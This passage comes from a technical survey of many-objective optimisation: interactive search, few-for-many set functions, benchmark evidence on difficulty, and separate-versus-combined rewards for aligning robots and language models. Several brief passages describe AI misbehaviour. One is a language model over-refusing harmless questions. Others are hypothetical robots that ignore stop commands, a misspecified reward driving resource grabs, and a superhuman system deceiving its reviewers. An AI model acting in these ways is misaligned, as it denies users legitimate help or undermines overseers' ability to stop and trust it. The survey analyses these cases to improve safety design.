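This is 1.52 at a corner such as (1, 0, 0) and 1.81 at the balanced centre. A user who sets equally unattainable targets for all the objectives is therefore steered towards a solution that has the worst value on the front for one of them.

### Alternating search and questions

A reachable target can also be a poor choice. An owner who assumes that a useful robot must be clumsy might ask for (9.5, 2). The nearest of the five robots is at (10, 0), and a search concentrated there might never find the one at (8, 8). Interactive methods reduce this risk by showing the user some solutions, asking for a revised preference and continuing the search.

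The questions vary by method. Some methods fit a scalarization to the user's comparisons of pairs of solutions. In WWW-NIMBUS, the user specifies which objectives should improve and which may get worse. NAUTILUS starts from a very poor point and improves all objectives together, so the user can decide how much each should gain without giving up anything already achieved.

Li and colleagues tested successive targets on share portfolios, using data on 58 companies listed in Shenzhen. One version of the problem had three objectives, including expected return and risk, and the other had five. The first target was deliberately unrealistic, and with it the preference-based algorithms did about as well as the other algorithms. When given a second, more realistic target, R-NSGA-II and PBEA moved much closer to the desired region. In the three-objective version, some of their solutions beat the second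 target, so the researchers adjusted it again. The two algorithms based on MOEA/D responded poorly, possibly because the objectives had very different scales.

The researchers chose all three targets themselves, so the test shows that some algorithms can adapt when the target changes, but not whether real investors would revise their targets sensibly. Part of the measured improvement also arose because the measure itself depends on the target. A population that has gathered around one target may have lost the variety needed to reach another, so late corrections can require a lot of extra computation.

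### A few solutions for many objectives

The third approach needs no target. It looks for K solutions, with K far below the number of objectives m, such that at least one of them does well on each objective. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Few for Many*, express this with a Tchebycheff set function. With fᵢ as a cost to be minimised and zᵢ* as its ideal value, the function to minimise is

g(x₁, …, x_K) = maxᵢ λᵢ [minₖ fᵢ(xₖ) − zᵢ*]

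The inner minimum finds the best member of the set for each objective, and the outer maximum finds the objective that the set serves worst. The weights λᵢ are positive. With K = 1 this is the ordinary Tchebycheff function.

Two features make g hard to optimise. It has sharp corners, which slow gradient-based methods, and only one objective and one solution determine its value at any moment. The second feature also allows an optimal set to contain needlessly poor solutions. With weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and an ideal of zero, the sets {(1, 8, 8), (3, 1, 1)} and {(1, 8, 8), (3, 2, 2)} both have the value 0.98, although (3, 2, 2) is worse than (3, 1, 1) on the second and third objectives and equal on the first.

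Lin and colleagues therefore replace both operations with smooth approximations:

sᵢ = −μ ln[exp(−fᵢ(x₁)/μ) + … + exp(−fᵢ(x_K)/μ)]

g_μ = μ ln[exp(λ₁(s₁ − z₁*)/μ) + … + exp(λₘ(sₘ − zₘ*)/μ)]

As μ approaches zero, g_μ approaches g. For any positive μ, lowering any objective value of any member lowers g_μ. Every member of a set that minimizes g_μ must therefore be Pareto optimal, because replacing a dominated member with a solution that dominates it would lower g_μ further.

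### Experiments with 100 or more objectives

Lin and colleagues first used 128 or 1,024 random bowl-shaped functions of ten variables, each with a minimum of zero. The table gives the value of the worst-served objective, averaged over 50 runs. Ding and colleagues' sum-of-minimum method minimises the average of the objectives' best values instead of the largest of them.

| Objectives | Solutions | Random weighted sums | Sum-of-minimum | Tchebycheff set | Smoothed version |
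|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 4.64 | 1.86 | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| 128 | 6 | 3.81 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 10 | 3.68 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 4.16 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.41 |

The smoothed function is designed to reduce the worst cost, so its lead here is expected. More surprisingly, it also had a lower average cost than the sum-of-minimum method in 10 of 12 settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sum-of-minimum method gets stuck with a poor assignment of objectives to solutions.

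In another test, each of 1,000 data points was an objective, and the solutions were linear models fitted to the points. With ten models and little noise, the largest error was 0.50 for the smoothed function and 3.46 for the sum-of-minimum method. With five models, the largest errors were closer, at 2.10 for the smoothed function and 2.50 for the sum-of-minimum method, but the sum-of-minimum method had less than half the smoothed function's average error. The data came from as many linear models as each method was allowed to use, so a small set that fitted nearly all the points was known to exist.

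*An Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Few-for-Many Optimization* (Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for problems where gradients are unavailable. It takes the best value the set achieves on each objective and minimises the sum of these values. Like SMS-EMOA, it adds one child at a time, then removes the solution whose loss increases the sum least. One parent comes from an archive of the best solution found for each objective, and is usually good at an objective on which the current set does badly.

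With five solutions and 25 to 100 objectives, Shang and colleagues' algorithm was best in all 20 cases on existing benchmarks and in 31 of 32 on new ones. But on some of the new problems, choosing five solutions from NSGA-II's final population worked almost as well. The totals on one problem with 100 objectives were 10.35 for NSGA-II and 10.32 for the new algorithm. Shang and colleagues had built those 100 objectives from three underlying ones, so NSGA-II was spreading its population along a low-dimensional front. They acknowledge that their approach relies on groups of objectives that one solution can serve together. If all 100 objectives need different solutions, no set of five will serve them well.

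### Matching objectives to solutions

*Many-Objective Multi-Solution Transport* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the objectives among the solutions explicitly. Its method, MosT, alternates between matching objectives to solutions and improving the solutions. The matching step computes a table of weights that assigns objectives to the solutions that serve them best, with the same total weight for every objective and the same total weight for every solution. The improvement step then changes each solution in a direction that worsens none of the objectives matched to it. Giving every solution the same total weight stops one solution from taking over most of the objectives while the others go untrained. The Tchebycheff set function has no such requirement, so one solution may serve 90 objectives and another only two, if that gives the best worst case.

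MosT was tested on federated learning, in which many devices train shared models without pooling their data. Each device was an objective and used whichever model suited it best. With 30 devices, MosT's average accuracy on three artificial data sets was 84%, 90% and 92%, compared with 77%, 87% and 91% for the best alternative on each. On real handwriting data with 206 devices, MosT led by about one percentage point.

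In Lin and colleagues' tests with 128 objectives and six solutions, MosT's worst objective value (lower is better) was 0.96, about seven times that of the smoothed function. MosT took 5,500 seconds, compared with 58 for the smoothed function, because it handles a separate gradient for every pair of objective and solution. With 1,024 objectives, it could not finish in a reasonable time. Li and colleagues found MosT about as fast as its competitors on 206 devices, but they used shortcuts such as computing the directions from only part of each network.

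### Sets with no acceptable member

Suppose three robots have the following shortfalls from a perfect score of 10.

| Robot | Usefulness | Breakages | Collisions | Privacy | Stopping when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Q | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, the best pair is P and Q, because on every objective one of them is within 1 point of perfect. But P almost never stops when told, and Q is useless and breaks things. An owner who wants at least 5 points on everything needs R, which the search discards. The models trained with MosT specialised in a similar way. The average loss across all models and objectives rose at first, while the loss of the best model for each objective kept falling.

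Specialisation does no harm when users can apply different members to different objectives. *AIM* (2024) describes MOSA, a software-testing algorithm that looks for a set of tests that each meet one objective. The engineer can run them all, so no single test has to be balanced. Similarly, each device in federated learning only needs a model that works on its own data. But a household needs one robot that is acceptable on all five objectives at once.

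Some proposed applications don't account for this difference. *Few-for-Many Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose a small set of options when each option's scores must be estimated from noisy trials. One of its examples is choosing a few treatments that together do well on effectiveness and safety. A harmless but useless drug and an effective but toxic one would together meet that criterion, though a patient should take neither.

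Their paper also offers a remedy for one version of the problem, in which the designer puts the objectives into groups and a single option must serve all the objectives in a group. For each group, the method chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall from the best available score is smallest. If all five of the robot's objectives are in one group, it chooses R, which is at most 2 points behind the best robot on any objective, while P and Q are each 8 points behind on at least one.

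A manufacturer that can sell several models could treat each type of owner as an objective, scored by that owner's scalarization of all five quantities. Every robot in the resulting set would be judged as a whole by someone who might use it. Shang and colleagues' benchmarks have this form, since each of their 100 objectives is a Tchebycheff function of the same three scores. With 100 types of owner, a set that satisfies 99 of them perfectly and fails one completely has a higher total score than a set that gives every owner 98% of what they want. The Tchebycheff set function, which uses a maximum instead of a sum, ranks the second set higher.

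## Does the difficulty come from the number of objectives or from the problem?

On one of the 100-objective problems in the last section, NSGA-II did almost as well as a specialised algorithm, because all 100 objectives came from three underlying scores. On DTLZ1 with only ten objectives, NSGA-II's solutions were on average much worse than random ones. The number of objectives therefore does not determine how hard a problem is, but researchers disagree about how much it matters.

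Some researchers hold that each added objective makes search harder by weakening dominance. Wang and colleagues argue geometrically that, within a small ball around any return vector, the share of the space that dominates the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/2^(m−1), where m is the number of objectives. Others hold that the number of objectives is a proxy for things that often come with it, such as conflict between objectives, the shape of the front and the peculiarities of a few popular test problems.

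### Steps that improve every objective

In the argument, all changes in scores within the ball are equally likely. But a search changes the policy, and the problem determines how that changes the scores.

Suppose a robot's behaviour depends on many adjustable settings. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the settings raises that objective fastest. A small step raises the objective if it is less than 90° from the gradient, so a random small step has an even chance of raising it. With m objectives whose gradients are all at right angles, a random step raises all of them with probability 1/2^m, which is 1 in 32 for five objectives and 1 in 1,024 for ten. If the gradients all point the same way, the probability is 1/2 however many objectives there are.

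Between these cases, the angles determine how fast the chance falls. If every pair of gradients is 60° apart, the chance is 1/(m + 1) for m objectives, or 1 in 11 for ten. For two objectives at an angle θ, it is (180° − θ)/360°, which reaches zero when the gradients point in opposite directions. Two opposed objectives can therefore block a search that ten aligned ones would not slow down.

The angles between the gradients also change during the search. An untrained robot that learns to recognise furniture gets better at chores and breaks less, so the gradients point in roughly the same direction. Later, driving faster lets the robot finish more chores but causes more collisions. At a Pareto-optimal policy whose settings are all inside their allowed ranges, some weighted sum of the gradients is zero, so no small step improves every objective to first order.

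A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Each objective's score falls with the squared distance from its own ideal settings. The ideals are equally far apart, and each is at distance 1 from their common centre. The Pareto-optimal settings are the ideals and everything between them. We start directly above the centre and calculate the chance that a small random step improves every objective.

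| Distance from the Pareto-optimal settings | 2 objectives | 5 objectives | 10 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 45% | 44% |
| 1 | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.01% | 1 in 7 million |

Far from the front, the number of objectives hardly affects the chance that a small step dominates the current settings. Close to the front, that chance falls even with two objectives, but far more with ten. In every row, half of all small steps still move the robot closer to the Pareto-optimal settings and would improve an equally weighted sum of the objectives. Useful steps are therefore as common with ten objectives as with two, but few of them pass a dominance test.

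Schütze, Lara and Coello Coello (2011), in *On the influence of the number of objectives*, proposed this measure of difficulty, the range of directions that improve all objectives. They argue that counting the non-dominated members of a population, as most earlier work did, can mislead. For a general class of problems with a single peak per objective, they conjecture that adding an objective makes the search harder, but not enough to matter in practice, and their experiments support this. The model above suggests that this conclusion holds when the search needs to get only moderately close to the front, but that extra objectives could do a great deal of harm when it relies on dominance for high precision.

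### Ten objectives on 18 kinds of problem

If the number of objectives were the main cause, NSGA-II should fail on most problems with ten objectives. Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues tested this on 18 types of problem in *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020). They combined three curvatures of the front (flat, bulging towards the ideal point or bulging away from it), two outlines (triangular or inverted triangular) and three shapes of the region of possible scores, which shrinks, stays the same size or grows as a search approaches the front. DTLZ1 to DTLZ4 all have triangular fronts and shrinking regions.

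They compared NSGA-II with MOEA/D, NSGA-III, MOEA/DD and θ-DEA on problems with 3, 5, 8 and 10 objectives. Each algorithm ran 51 times per problem for 1,000 rounds, with a population of 275 for ten objectives. All 18 problem types use the same distance function g, which is zero on the front, averages about 540 for random solutions and reaches about 1,100 at worst. The table gives the ten-objective results for the six types with flat fronts.

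| Outline | Region near the front | Average g, NSGA-II | Average g, other four | NSGA-II's place on hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | Shrinks | 1,007 | 0.001 to 3.8 | Last, with zero |
| Triangular | Same size | 0.061 | 0.001 or less | Tied for last |
| Triangular | Grows | 82 | 0.2 to 2.2 | Last |
| Inverted | Shrinks | 0.046 | 0.001 or less | First |
| Inverted | Same size | 0.022 | Less than 0.001 | First |
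| Inverted | Grows | 70 | 0 to 53 | First |

The first two rows have the same front and ten objectives each, but NSGA-II's distance differs between them by a factor of more than 16,000. It collapsed on only three of the 18 types, the three with triangular fronts and shrinking regions. It had the best hypervolume on nine types with both eight and ten objectives.

Ishibuchi and colleagues attribute the three collapses to dominance-resistant solutions. With three objectives to be minimised, a shrinking region with a triangular front includes solutions such as (0.000001, 0.000001, 100), which almost nothing dominates. The other types have no solutions like this. To test this explanation, they added αg to every objective, with α small, which leaves the front unchanged because g is zero there. With α = 0.01, that solution becomes roughly (0.99, 0.99, 101), and the balanced front solution (0.33,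 0.33, 0.33) now dominates it. In runs with eight and ten objectives, NSGA-II did worse than random search at α = 0, but even a small α brought it much closer to the front.

In the experiment described earlier, enlarging the region of DTLZ1 where solutions resist dominance made NSGA-II fail with only three objectives. Adding objectives to the original problem also made it fail. Removing the resistant region largely prevented the failure, even with ten objectives.

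### How far these results generalise

The nine wins are weaker evidence than the α experiment, because seven of them are on inverted fronts, which most of the competitors' fixed directions miss. The count also depends on the measure. With ten objectives, NSGA-II was best on five types by hypervolume with a reference point closer to the front, and on six by inverted generational distance.

NSGA-II also had the worst average g on 16 of the 18 types, so its convergence was weak even where its hypervolume was best. It achieved the best hypervolume there by spreading its solutions more widely. In the growing regions, a large g also has less effect than its size suggests, because a g of 82 changes each score by at most about 7% of its range.

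All 18 types have separate distance variables, as DTLZ2 does, so some changes improve every objective at once. Ishibuchi and colleagues acknowledge that this structure helps NSGA-II and that most popular benchmarks have it. A real robot's settings may not separate this way. A change that improves its grip on plates may also slow it down, and fewer changes would then count as improvements under dominance than on these problems.

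Researchers also disagree about how common dominance-resistant solutions are outside benchmarks. Ishibuchi and colleagues consider it unrealistic that, in problems like DTLZ1, a solution can be optimal on all but one objective at once. Zheng and colleagues reply in effect that the weak Pareto boundaries behind such solutions occur in many practical problems, including travelling-salesperson problems and automatic map generation. They also show that these boundaries can exist with only two objectives.

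Neither explanation covers every failure, since the proof that NSGA-II fails on OneMinMax from three objectives onwards blames the crowding distance.

### When an extra objective helps

Even when the problem is fixed, adding an objective can make it harder or easier. Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, proved this for a problem on strings of n bits. Strings of some ones followed by some zeros, such as 100000 and 111000, all score n + 1. The string of all ones is the optimum and scores n + 2. Every other string scores its number of zeros.

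A search that maximises this score first collects zeros, which leads it away from the optimum. It then reaches the path, where every string scores n + 1, so it wanders back and forth. A simple algorithm that keeps one string and flips each bit with probability 1/n needs about n³ steps on average.

Brockhoff and colleagues then added a second objective and used GSEMO, the simple algorithm that found the whole front of OneMinMax.

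| Objectives | Steps to find the whole front | Points on the front | Solutions kept at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | Order n³ | 1 | 1 |
| Original score and number of ones | At most order n² log n | 1 | Up to order n |
| Original score and number of zeros | Exponential, almost always | 2 | At most 3 |

The number of ones guides the search along the path towards the optimum, but the number of zeros pushes it back to the start, so the search can reach the optimum only by flipping at least a third of the bits at once.

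These results are evidence against using the number of non-dominated solutions to measure difficulty. The fast search may have to keep on the order of n mutually non-dominated solutions, while the exponentially slow one never keeps more than three. The results also show that correlation can mislead. Almost every random string is off the path, and off the path the original score equals the number of zeros. In a random sample, the harmful objective would therefore seem to agree perfectly with the original score, and the helpful one would seem to conflict with it completely. The conflict that matters occurs only on the path, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

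Adding a second objective can help even if that objective is hard to optimize alone. Brockhoff and colleagues also combined the original score with its mirror image, which swaps the roles of zeros and ones. Optimizing either score alone takes about n³ steps, but GSEMO finds the optimum of both in at most order n² log n steps.

Adding an objective can make two solutions incomparable when one used to dominate the other, or it can rank two solutions that used to tie. Either change helps if it steers the search towards the front and hurts if it steers the search away. For example, many early versions of the household robot finish no chores, so they tie on usefulness. Adding an objective that counts the dishes that reach the dishwasher would separate them. Ties are rare when scores are continuous, so in that case a new objective almost always just removes rankings, which helps only if those rankings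 were leading the search to a dead end.

The proofs start from a single-objective problem built for the purpose, so they show that both effects can occur but not that they are typical. Brockhoff, Friedrich and colleagues (2009) later found both in experiments that started with more than one objective.

### Reaching the front

Part of the disagreement arises because "difficulty" can refer to three tasks: reaching the front, covering it and choosing from it.

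The number of objectives alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to reach the front. Finding one Pareto-optimal policy can even be trivial, since a robot that never moves is perfectly safe and its policy may already be Pareto-optimal. Adding objectives often increases the number of such policies. *Comparison-Based Complexity of Multiobjective Optimization* (Teytaud, 2011) analyses problems much like the model above, in which each objective depends on the distance to its own ideal settings. With N settings and m conflicting objectives whose ideals are far apart, the number of steps needed to get close to one Pareto-optimal point is proportional to N + 1 − m. For a robot with 20 settings, this factor is 19 for two objectives and 11 for ten, so extra objectives make this task easier.

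Teytaud's method for reaching that bound optimises a single objective in a suitable part of the search space, so it doesn't need dominance. Methods that use gradients can also avoid a penalty for extra objectives. Standard ones compute all m gradients at every step, but *An incremental descent method for multi-objective optimization* (Oliveira and Takahashi, 2021) presents one that computes only a constant number. It needs on the order of 1/ε² evaluations, regardless of m, to come within ε of a point where no small step improves every objective. This assumes that the gradients change smoothly, and such a point may not be Pareto-optimal if the problem has local optima.

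The number of objectives matters more when the search relies on dominance, and still more when the search is close to the Pareto front. Even then, the ECAI conference results of Ishibuchi and colleagues show that one ten-objective problem can be easy and another nearly impossible for the same algorithm.

### Covering the front

The number of objectives is a better guide to how much search is needed to cover the front, provided that the objectives conflict. *On the hardness of offline multiobjective optimization* (Teytaud, 2007) considers algorithms that use only dominance comparisons between candidates. If the front can be any sufficiently smooth surface, such an algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/ε^(m−1) comparisons to approximate the whole front to within ε, where m is the number of objectives. Random search needs about 1/ε^m evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors.

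The gap between random search and the best algorithm the bound allows narrows as the number of objectives, m, grows. If random search needs a million evaluations, the bound implies that a better algorithm needs at least about 1,000 comparisons for two objectives, 32,000 for four and 250,000 for ten, ignoring constants. Giving the algorithm exact scores instead of yes-or-no answers would not change this much. Teytaud estimates that scores stored in 64 bits can speed up the search by at most a factor of 64.

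The difficulty still depends heavily on the problem's structure. In the 2011 model with an ideal point for each objective, the work needed to cover all the Pareto-optimal settings is only proportional to N × m, because a search can find the m ideals one by one and fill in everything between them. With 20 settings, the factor is 40 for two objectives and 200 for ten. The work grows exponentially with the number of objectives in one paper and linearly in the other because the papers make different assumptions about the problem. For smoother fronts, the exponent in the exponential bound falls from m − 1 to (m − 1)/2.

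Redundant objectives don't count towards m in the exponential bound, and the bit-string measurements described earlier show how much smaller a front can be when its objectives are closely aligned.

### Choosing from the front

The number of objectives sets an upper limit on the work of choosing. An owner comparing 20 robots has 100 scores to read with five objectives and 200 with ten. But if all 20 robots stop equally reliably when told, the owner can ignore that objective, however important stopping is. If two objectives rise and fall together in fixed proportion, the owner only has to judge their combined importance. The difficulty of the choice depends on how many separate trade-offs remain among the available robots and how well the owner knows what those trade-offs are worth.

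Interaction with a user can also remove much of the need to cover the whole front. Teytaud states that the exponential bound does not apply when a user guides the search, because the user's answers restrict it to part of the front. The proofs and algorithm comparisons in this section do not measure how well people choose, so they provide no evidence on whether ten objectives confuse an owner more than five.

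### An experiment that could separate the causes

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to vary the number of objectives and the conflict between them separately. Knowles and Corne (2007), in *Quantifying the effects of objective space dimension in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*, took an early step by varying both the number of objectives and their correlation, and measuring how much of the front random sampling covered. But random sampling doesn't use dominance to choose new solutions, so it can't show why a search that relies on dominance gets worse.

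A fuller test would use policies for a real task with many measured outcomes, such as traffic control. Researchers could choose groups of three, five and ten objectives with similar levels of conflict from perhaps 30 outcomes, then choose several groups of ten with different levels. They could not match every level, because ten objectives cannot all conflict strongly with one another. They should measure conflict among the policies the search reaches, by estimating at several stages of training how often a small change to the policy improves every objective. A correlation computed from random policies would miss conflicts like the one in Brockhoff's example.

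The test should give the same number of evaluations to NSGA-II, a version of it with a repaired diversity rule, a method that uses search directions, a gradient method and random search. If results worsen with the number of objectives even when conflict is similar, the number itself matters. If they worsen mainly as conflict among groups of ten increases, the structure of the problem matters more. If only NSGA-II gets worse, the algorithm is the cause.

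Researchers should report distance from the best known front separately from coverage, and ask people to choose from the resulting policies. They should also repeat the test after adding near-copies of existing objectives, such as breakages counted by two slightly different sensors. Near-copies add objectives but almost no real conflict, so any loss of performance would show how much the number of objectives alone weakens the search.

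## What this means for keeping safety objectives separate

The household robot has had four safety objectives so far, but a cautious manufacturer could list nine: breakages, collisions with people, collisions with pets, private information, stopping when told, fire, water damage, medicines and unlocked doors. If usefulness splits into chores finished, speed and running cost, there are 12 objectives. Assuming independent scores, dominance would then rank only one in 2,048 random pairs of policies. The manufacturer must decide whether to keep the 12 scores separate or combine them.

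### One number or several

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and it defends using a single number as the reward. It argues that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. It treats multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem would also solve.

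There are also practical reasons to combine the rewards. A learning program can move its settings in only one direction at a time, so it needs some rule for turning 12 rewards into one direction. The owner also ends up choosing one robot, which ranks it above the alternatives whether or not anyone has written down the weights. Writing them down at least lets people criticize them.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single-number reward is a special case, a reward list of length one. They add that no single number can represent a strict priority order, in which any gain on stopping outweighs every gain on usefulness. This is true of continuous scores, but if both grades are whole numbers from 0 to 9, ten times the stopping grade plus the usefulness grade gives exactly this order.

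Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument doesn't depend on that point. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for collecting round pebbles and ends up quarrying stone and building a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Designers rarely specify a reward correctly at the first attempt, and separate rewards make mistakes easier to find, as with the broken vase discussed earlier. If preferences change, a program that has learned about every objective can adapt almost at once. A system that meets an unfamiliar trade-off can also refer the decision to a person or shut down. For example, a parrot might get loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

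One proposal is a cycle in which a program computes the best policies for all possible preferences, someone selects a policy, and people review the results. Its proponents acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its reviewers, and argue only that separate objectives would make the system more transparent.

Computing policies for all possible preferences is the step with the exponential cost. Most of the benefits on their list don't require it.

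### What each activity costs

"Keeping objectives separate" can mean measuring them separately, training on them separately, finding solutions across their Pareto front, or leaving them uncombined until someone makes a decision. These options require very different amounts of resources.

| Activity | Result | Work with 12 objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | A score on each objective | 12 scores per policy |
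| Training one policy | One policy | 12 reward estimates per step, and 66 comparisons if the method checks every pair |
| Covering the front | A policy for every trade-off | 352,716 weight vectors in steps of 0.1 |
| Deciding | One policy to use | 12 scores for each policy on the shortlist |

The step of 0.1 comes from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), which tested language models with two objectives at 11 weight vectors. Training a separate model for each vector took 101.94 GPU hours (hours on one graphics processor), or about 9.3 per model. At that rate, covering 12 objectives at the same step would take about 3.3 million GPU hours. An engineer investigating an accident needs only one alternative policy per objective, trained with extra weight on that objective, which would take 12 runs and about 111 GPU hours.

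Measuring more objectives takes little extra work when the same trials produce every score, but rare failures need many trials. Confirming a limit of one ignored stop command in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. Confirming nine such limits with the same overall confidence takes about 5,200 for each. If each limit needs its own trials, the total grows slightly faster than the number of objectives, but far more slowly than exponentially.

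### Measuring objectives separately

A separate safety score is only as reliable as the scorer that produces it. Lee and colleagues found that models trained for harmlessness on one dataset refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness scorer used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second scorer penalised them. Without the second scorer, keeping harmlessness separate from helpfulness would not have exposed the fault.

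*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) analyses whether a program could infer separate objectives from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. A person sees two recordings and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they cannot be compared. In the paper's model, the answer depends on how far the first recording leads the second on each objective. A large total lead makes a clear preference likely, and leads that vary widely across objectives make "cannot be compared" likely.

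Different objectives can give the same totals and spreads. Suppose one robot leads another by 3 on stopping and ties on two other objectives. Subtracting each lead from twice the average lead changes (3, 0, 0) to (−1, 2, 2). The total and spread stay the same, so the model predicts the same answers. A program could therefore learn a "stopping" objective on which the robot that stops more reliably scores worse. With two objectives, the same calculation just swaps them, so the only problem is working out which is which.

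Drago and colleagues prove that once the program has learned the pattern of answers exactly, it can always recover a policy that is best for the equally weighted sum of the objectives. With two objectives, every policy that is best for a weighted sum of the learned objectives is also best for some weighted sum of the true ones. With three, such a policy is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal only if the weights are close to equal. For other weights, their bound allows another policy to be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the widest objective's range. Beyond three objectives, they call the guarantees vacuous. A designer with nine safety objectives should therefore ask people about each one separately. The number of questions this takes is roughly proportional to the number of objectives.

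### Training one policy on separate rewards

Several methods keep the rewards separate during training but return a single policy. They still combine the rewards at every step, and the rule they use matters a great deal for safety.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) reduces the computation needed to choose how much weight each objective gets. Older methods compare the gradients of n objectives across all d model parameters, which takes about n²d operations, or a trillion for ten objectives and ten billion parameters. The paper's method, PAMA, instead uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected on each objective. It needs about n operations, or ten in this example. The reduction applies only to choosing the weights, and training still requires generating text, scoring it and updating the model.

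The ten-objective figure comes from a calculation, not an experiment. The main experiments used PAMA to optimise two objectives at a time, one of which was always response length. The other was positive sentiment for a model with 125 million parameters, humour for one with 1.5 billion and harmlessness for one with 7 billion. PAMA did better overall than a fixed weighted sum and an older gradient method in all three tests.

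PAMA's rule may become too strict as objectives are added. It treats negative advantages as zero and picks the weights that bring the combined advantage as close to zero as possible. If an action is no better than expected on even one objective, the combined advantage is zero. Applied action by action to 12 independent objectives, this rule would encourage only about one action in 4,096. He and Maghsudi also prove that training converges to a point where no small change improves every objective, but a robot that never stops when told to can be at such a point.

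*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, arguing that strict methods get stuck at cautious compromises and that training should sometimes let one objective get worse for a while. Its method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, reduces the penalty for harming an objective when the weighted total of the others improves.

They tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters, weighting helpfulness and harmlessness equally. A second language model, acting as judge, gave it an average score of 7.49, compared with 7.03 for the best competing multi-objective method and 7.13 for a model trained on one objective. It also had the highest harmlessness score, 9.28. On another dataset, its hypervolume was about 32% larger than that of a method that writes target rewards into the prompt, equivalent to a gain of about 15% per objective. They also ran a test with three objectives.

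The leniency that works with two or three objectives could be dangerous with 12. Suppose an action has an advantage of 0.1 on each of 11 equally weighted objectives and −5 on stopping when told. The plain total is −3.9, so ordinary training discourages the action. With the method's temperature at 0.05, one of the best settings in Tan and colleagues' tests, the penalty of 5 shrinks to about 0.013. The total becomes about 1.09, and training encourages the action. They prove under certain assumptions that the leniency fades as training converges, but acknowledge that it might remain active for a long time. A designer could avoid this danger by never applying the leniency to safety objectives.

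*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from robot training with more objectives, using a suite in which several tasks have ten or more reward terms. Its method, GCR-PPO, estimates the value of each term separately and computes a gradient for each. If two gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part from the one with lower priority. Across 13 standard tasks, it improved on the usual summed reward by 4.6% on average, and by 9.5% when custom tasks were included. The gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflict.

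GCR-PPO gives the task priority over terms that regularise behaviour, such as penalties for excessive force or for reaching a joint's limit. Suppose the task improves fastest in direction (1, 0) and a safety term in direction (−2, 1). The method removes the part of the safety direction that opposes the task, leaving (0, 1), then adds the task direction to get (1, 1). Moving in this direction improves the task but makes safety worse. If safety had priority, the combined direction would be (−1.8, 1.4), which improves safety but worsens task performance. For a household robot, the designer would probably want at least some safety objectives to have priority over the task.

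### Covering a language model's front

Lee and colleagues try to cover the front with one model, which is given the weights in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method, MAESTRO, draws the training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weight vectors, and repeatedly shifts it towards the preferences that the current model serves worst. This is meant to prevent training from neglecting a small but difficult group of preferences just because they hardly affect the average.

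Training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, less than a tenth of the GPU time needed for 11 separate models. With harmlessness and helpfulness as objectives, MAESTRO achieved a weighted reward of 0.76 for its worst-served preference, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method tested. It had no such lead on a summarisation task whose two objectives hardly conflicted.

These tests used two or three objectives. With three, Lee and colleagues evaluated 13 weight vectors, although steps of 0.1 would give 66. Each shift of the distribution used eight sampled responses. With 12 objectives, that may be too few to find neglected preferences, because weight vectors that strongly favour one objective are rare.

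Covering the whole front may also be undesirable. A model that accepts every weighting of the objectives also accepts one that gives harmlessness no weight. In one of their examples, a user asks which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals. With equal weights it adds advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refuses. A developer may want to offer the middle of this range but neither end.

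Few experiments of any kind use more than a handful of objectives. Among the alignment methods above, PAMA was tested mainly on two, and Pareto-Lenient Consensus and MAESTRO on at most three. The guarantees for learning from comparisons also stop at three objectives. GCR-PPO uses more objectives, but it trains one policy with fixed priorities and does not map a Pareto front. Evidence that separate rewards help with two or three objectives is therefore only weak evidence that they would help with 12.

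### A policy that wins on 11 objectives out of 12

Suppose robot J scores 9 out of 10 on each of 11 objectives and 0 on a twelfth, stopping when told, while robot K scores 8 on all 12. Most people would refuse to have J in the house, but many of the rules in earlier sections would not reject it.

| Rule | Preferred robot |
|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | Neither |
| Number of objectives won | J, by 11 to 1 |
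| Sum of scores | J, by 99 to 96 |
| Hypervolume measured from 0 | K, by 69 billion to 0 |
| Hypervolume measured from −10 | J, by less than 1% |
| Worst score | K, by 8 to 0 |
| Minimum of 5 on stopping | K |

Even Lorenz dominance, which favours equal scores, leaves the two unranked because J has the higher total. A weighted sum ranks K higher only if stopping has more than a ninth of the weight. If all weight vectors are equally likely, J ranks higher under 73% of them. Merging objectives can make this worse by limiting how much weight stopping can receive.

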